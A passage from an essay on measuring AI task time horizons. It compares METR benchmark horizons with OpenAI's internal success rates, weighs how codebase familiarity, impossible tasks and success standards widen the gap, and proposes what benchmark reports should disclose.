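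OpenAI's October success rates of 46% on 2-to-4-hour tasks and 35% on 4-to-8-hour tasks support a figure of this size. A METR-style curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is about an eighteenth of a working week, so the gap is smaller at 50% than at 80%. Part of Naam's factor therefore comes from the flatter curve on real work, where even short tasks fail fairly often.

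A constant gap would delay the forecasts but not overturn them. A factor of 33 or 41 is a little over five doublings, which at 3.6 months each moves the date for 100 person-years from mid-2030 to early 2032. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that finding holds up and the slower growth continues, it would matter more than a constant gap, because the horizon for real work would grow more slowly than forecast and no fixed delay could correct for that.

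Several things besides capability could widen the gap. The first is whose time the companies estimate. METR times newcomers to the code, who needed about 80 minutes more than maintainers on four small tickets of about the same length as Naam's horizons. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for someone who knows the code, adding 80 minutes raises the horizons from 16 and 9 minutes to 96 and 89, and the gap shrinks from factors of 33 and 41 to about 5.5 and 4. Four tickets are too few for a precise correction, but they suggest that familiarity with the code could by itself account for much of the gap.

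The standards of success differ too. OpenAI counts only unaided successes, so an agent that asks one sensible question about an unclear request may be counted as failing, whereas a contractor working on METR's tasks would have had complete instructions. Faisal reports that OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify.

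Some real tasks may also be impossible, for example because the agent lacks permission to open a file or the bug it has to fix doesn't exist. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible at every length, agents would have completed 54% and 41% of the possible ones in the two bands, and the same curve would give an 80% horizon of 34 minutes instead of 16. If more than 20% were impossible, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate, and the measured horizon would be zero however good the AI system was. Kwa makes the same point about benchmarks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

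Greenblatt estimated a far smaller gap. He thought time horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of 2 or 3, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. He made this estimate months before OpenAI and Google published the data Naam uses, and he didn't specify an 80% success rate. Naam's figures are fairly close to Greenblatt's after the corrections for context, but more than ten times as large without them. The companies could therefore settle much of this dispute by stating whose time they estimate and what share of the tasks a person could have completed.

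### What a score needs to state

A time horizon of 40 hours, reported alone, doesn't give forecasters most of what they need. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. These plots show how well human time predicts AI success at each task length. To forecast AI performance on projects, forecasters also need some facts about the tasks themselves.

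Anyone reporting a score should describe the context that the worker had, including whether the human time is for a newcomer or someone who knows the project, and what both the person and the AI system received at the start. The report should also state whether anyone measured the human time. Ideally, a sample of tasks, including some long ones, would have times for both kinds of worker.

A yes-or-no label for checkability is too coarse. Greenblatt distinguishes tasks an agent can check for itself as it works, tasks a developer can score but the agent can't easily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops most between the first and second kinds. A benchmark's designer can check any task that has an automatic scorer, but an agent that can run the scorer fifty times has a very different job from one that submits its work once.

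Designers should also report whether the work behind a score could be split. METR's rule against trivially splittable tasks isn't enough to determine this, as the C compiler showed, so they could add an estimate of how long a large team would need, or of the project's decomposed time horizon. For a product like Scalyr, a 40-hour score on work that one person has to keep in mind throughout may be better evidence than a 400-hour score on work that newcomers could finish in two-day stints.
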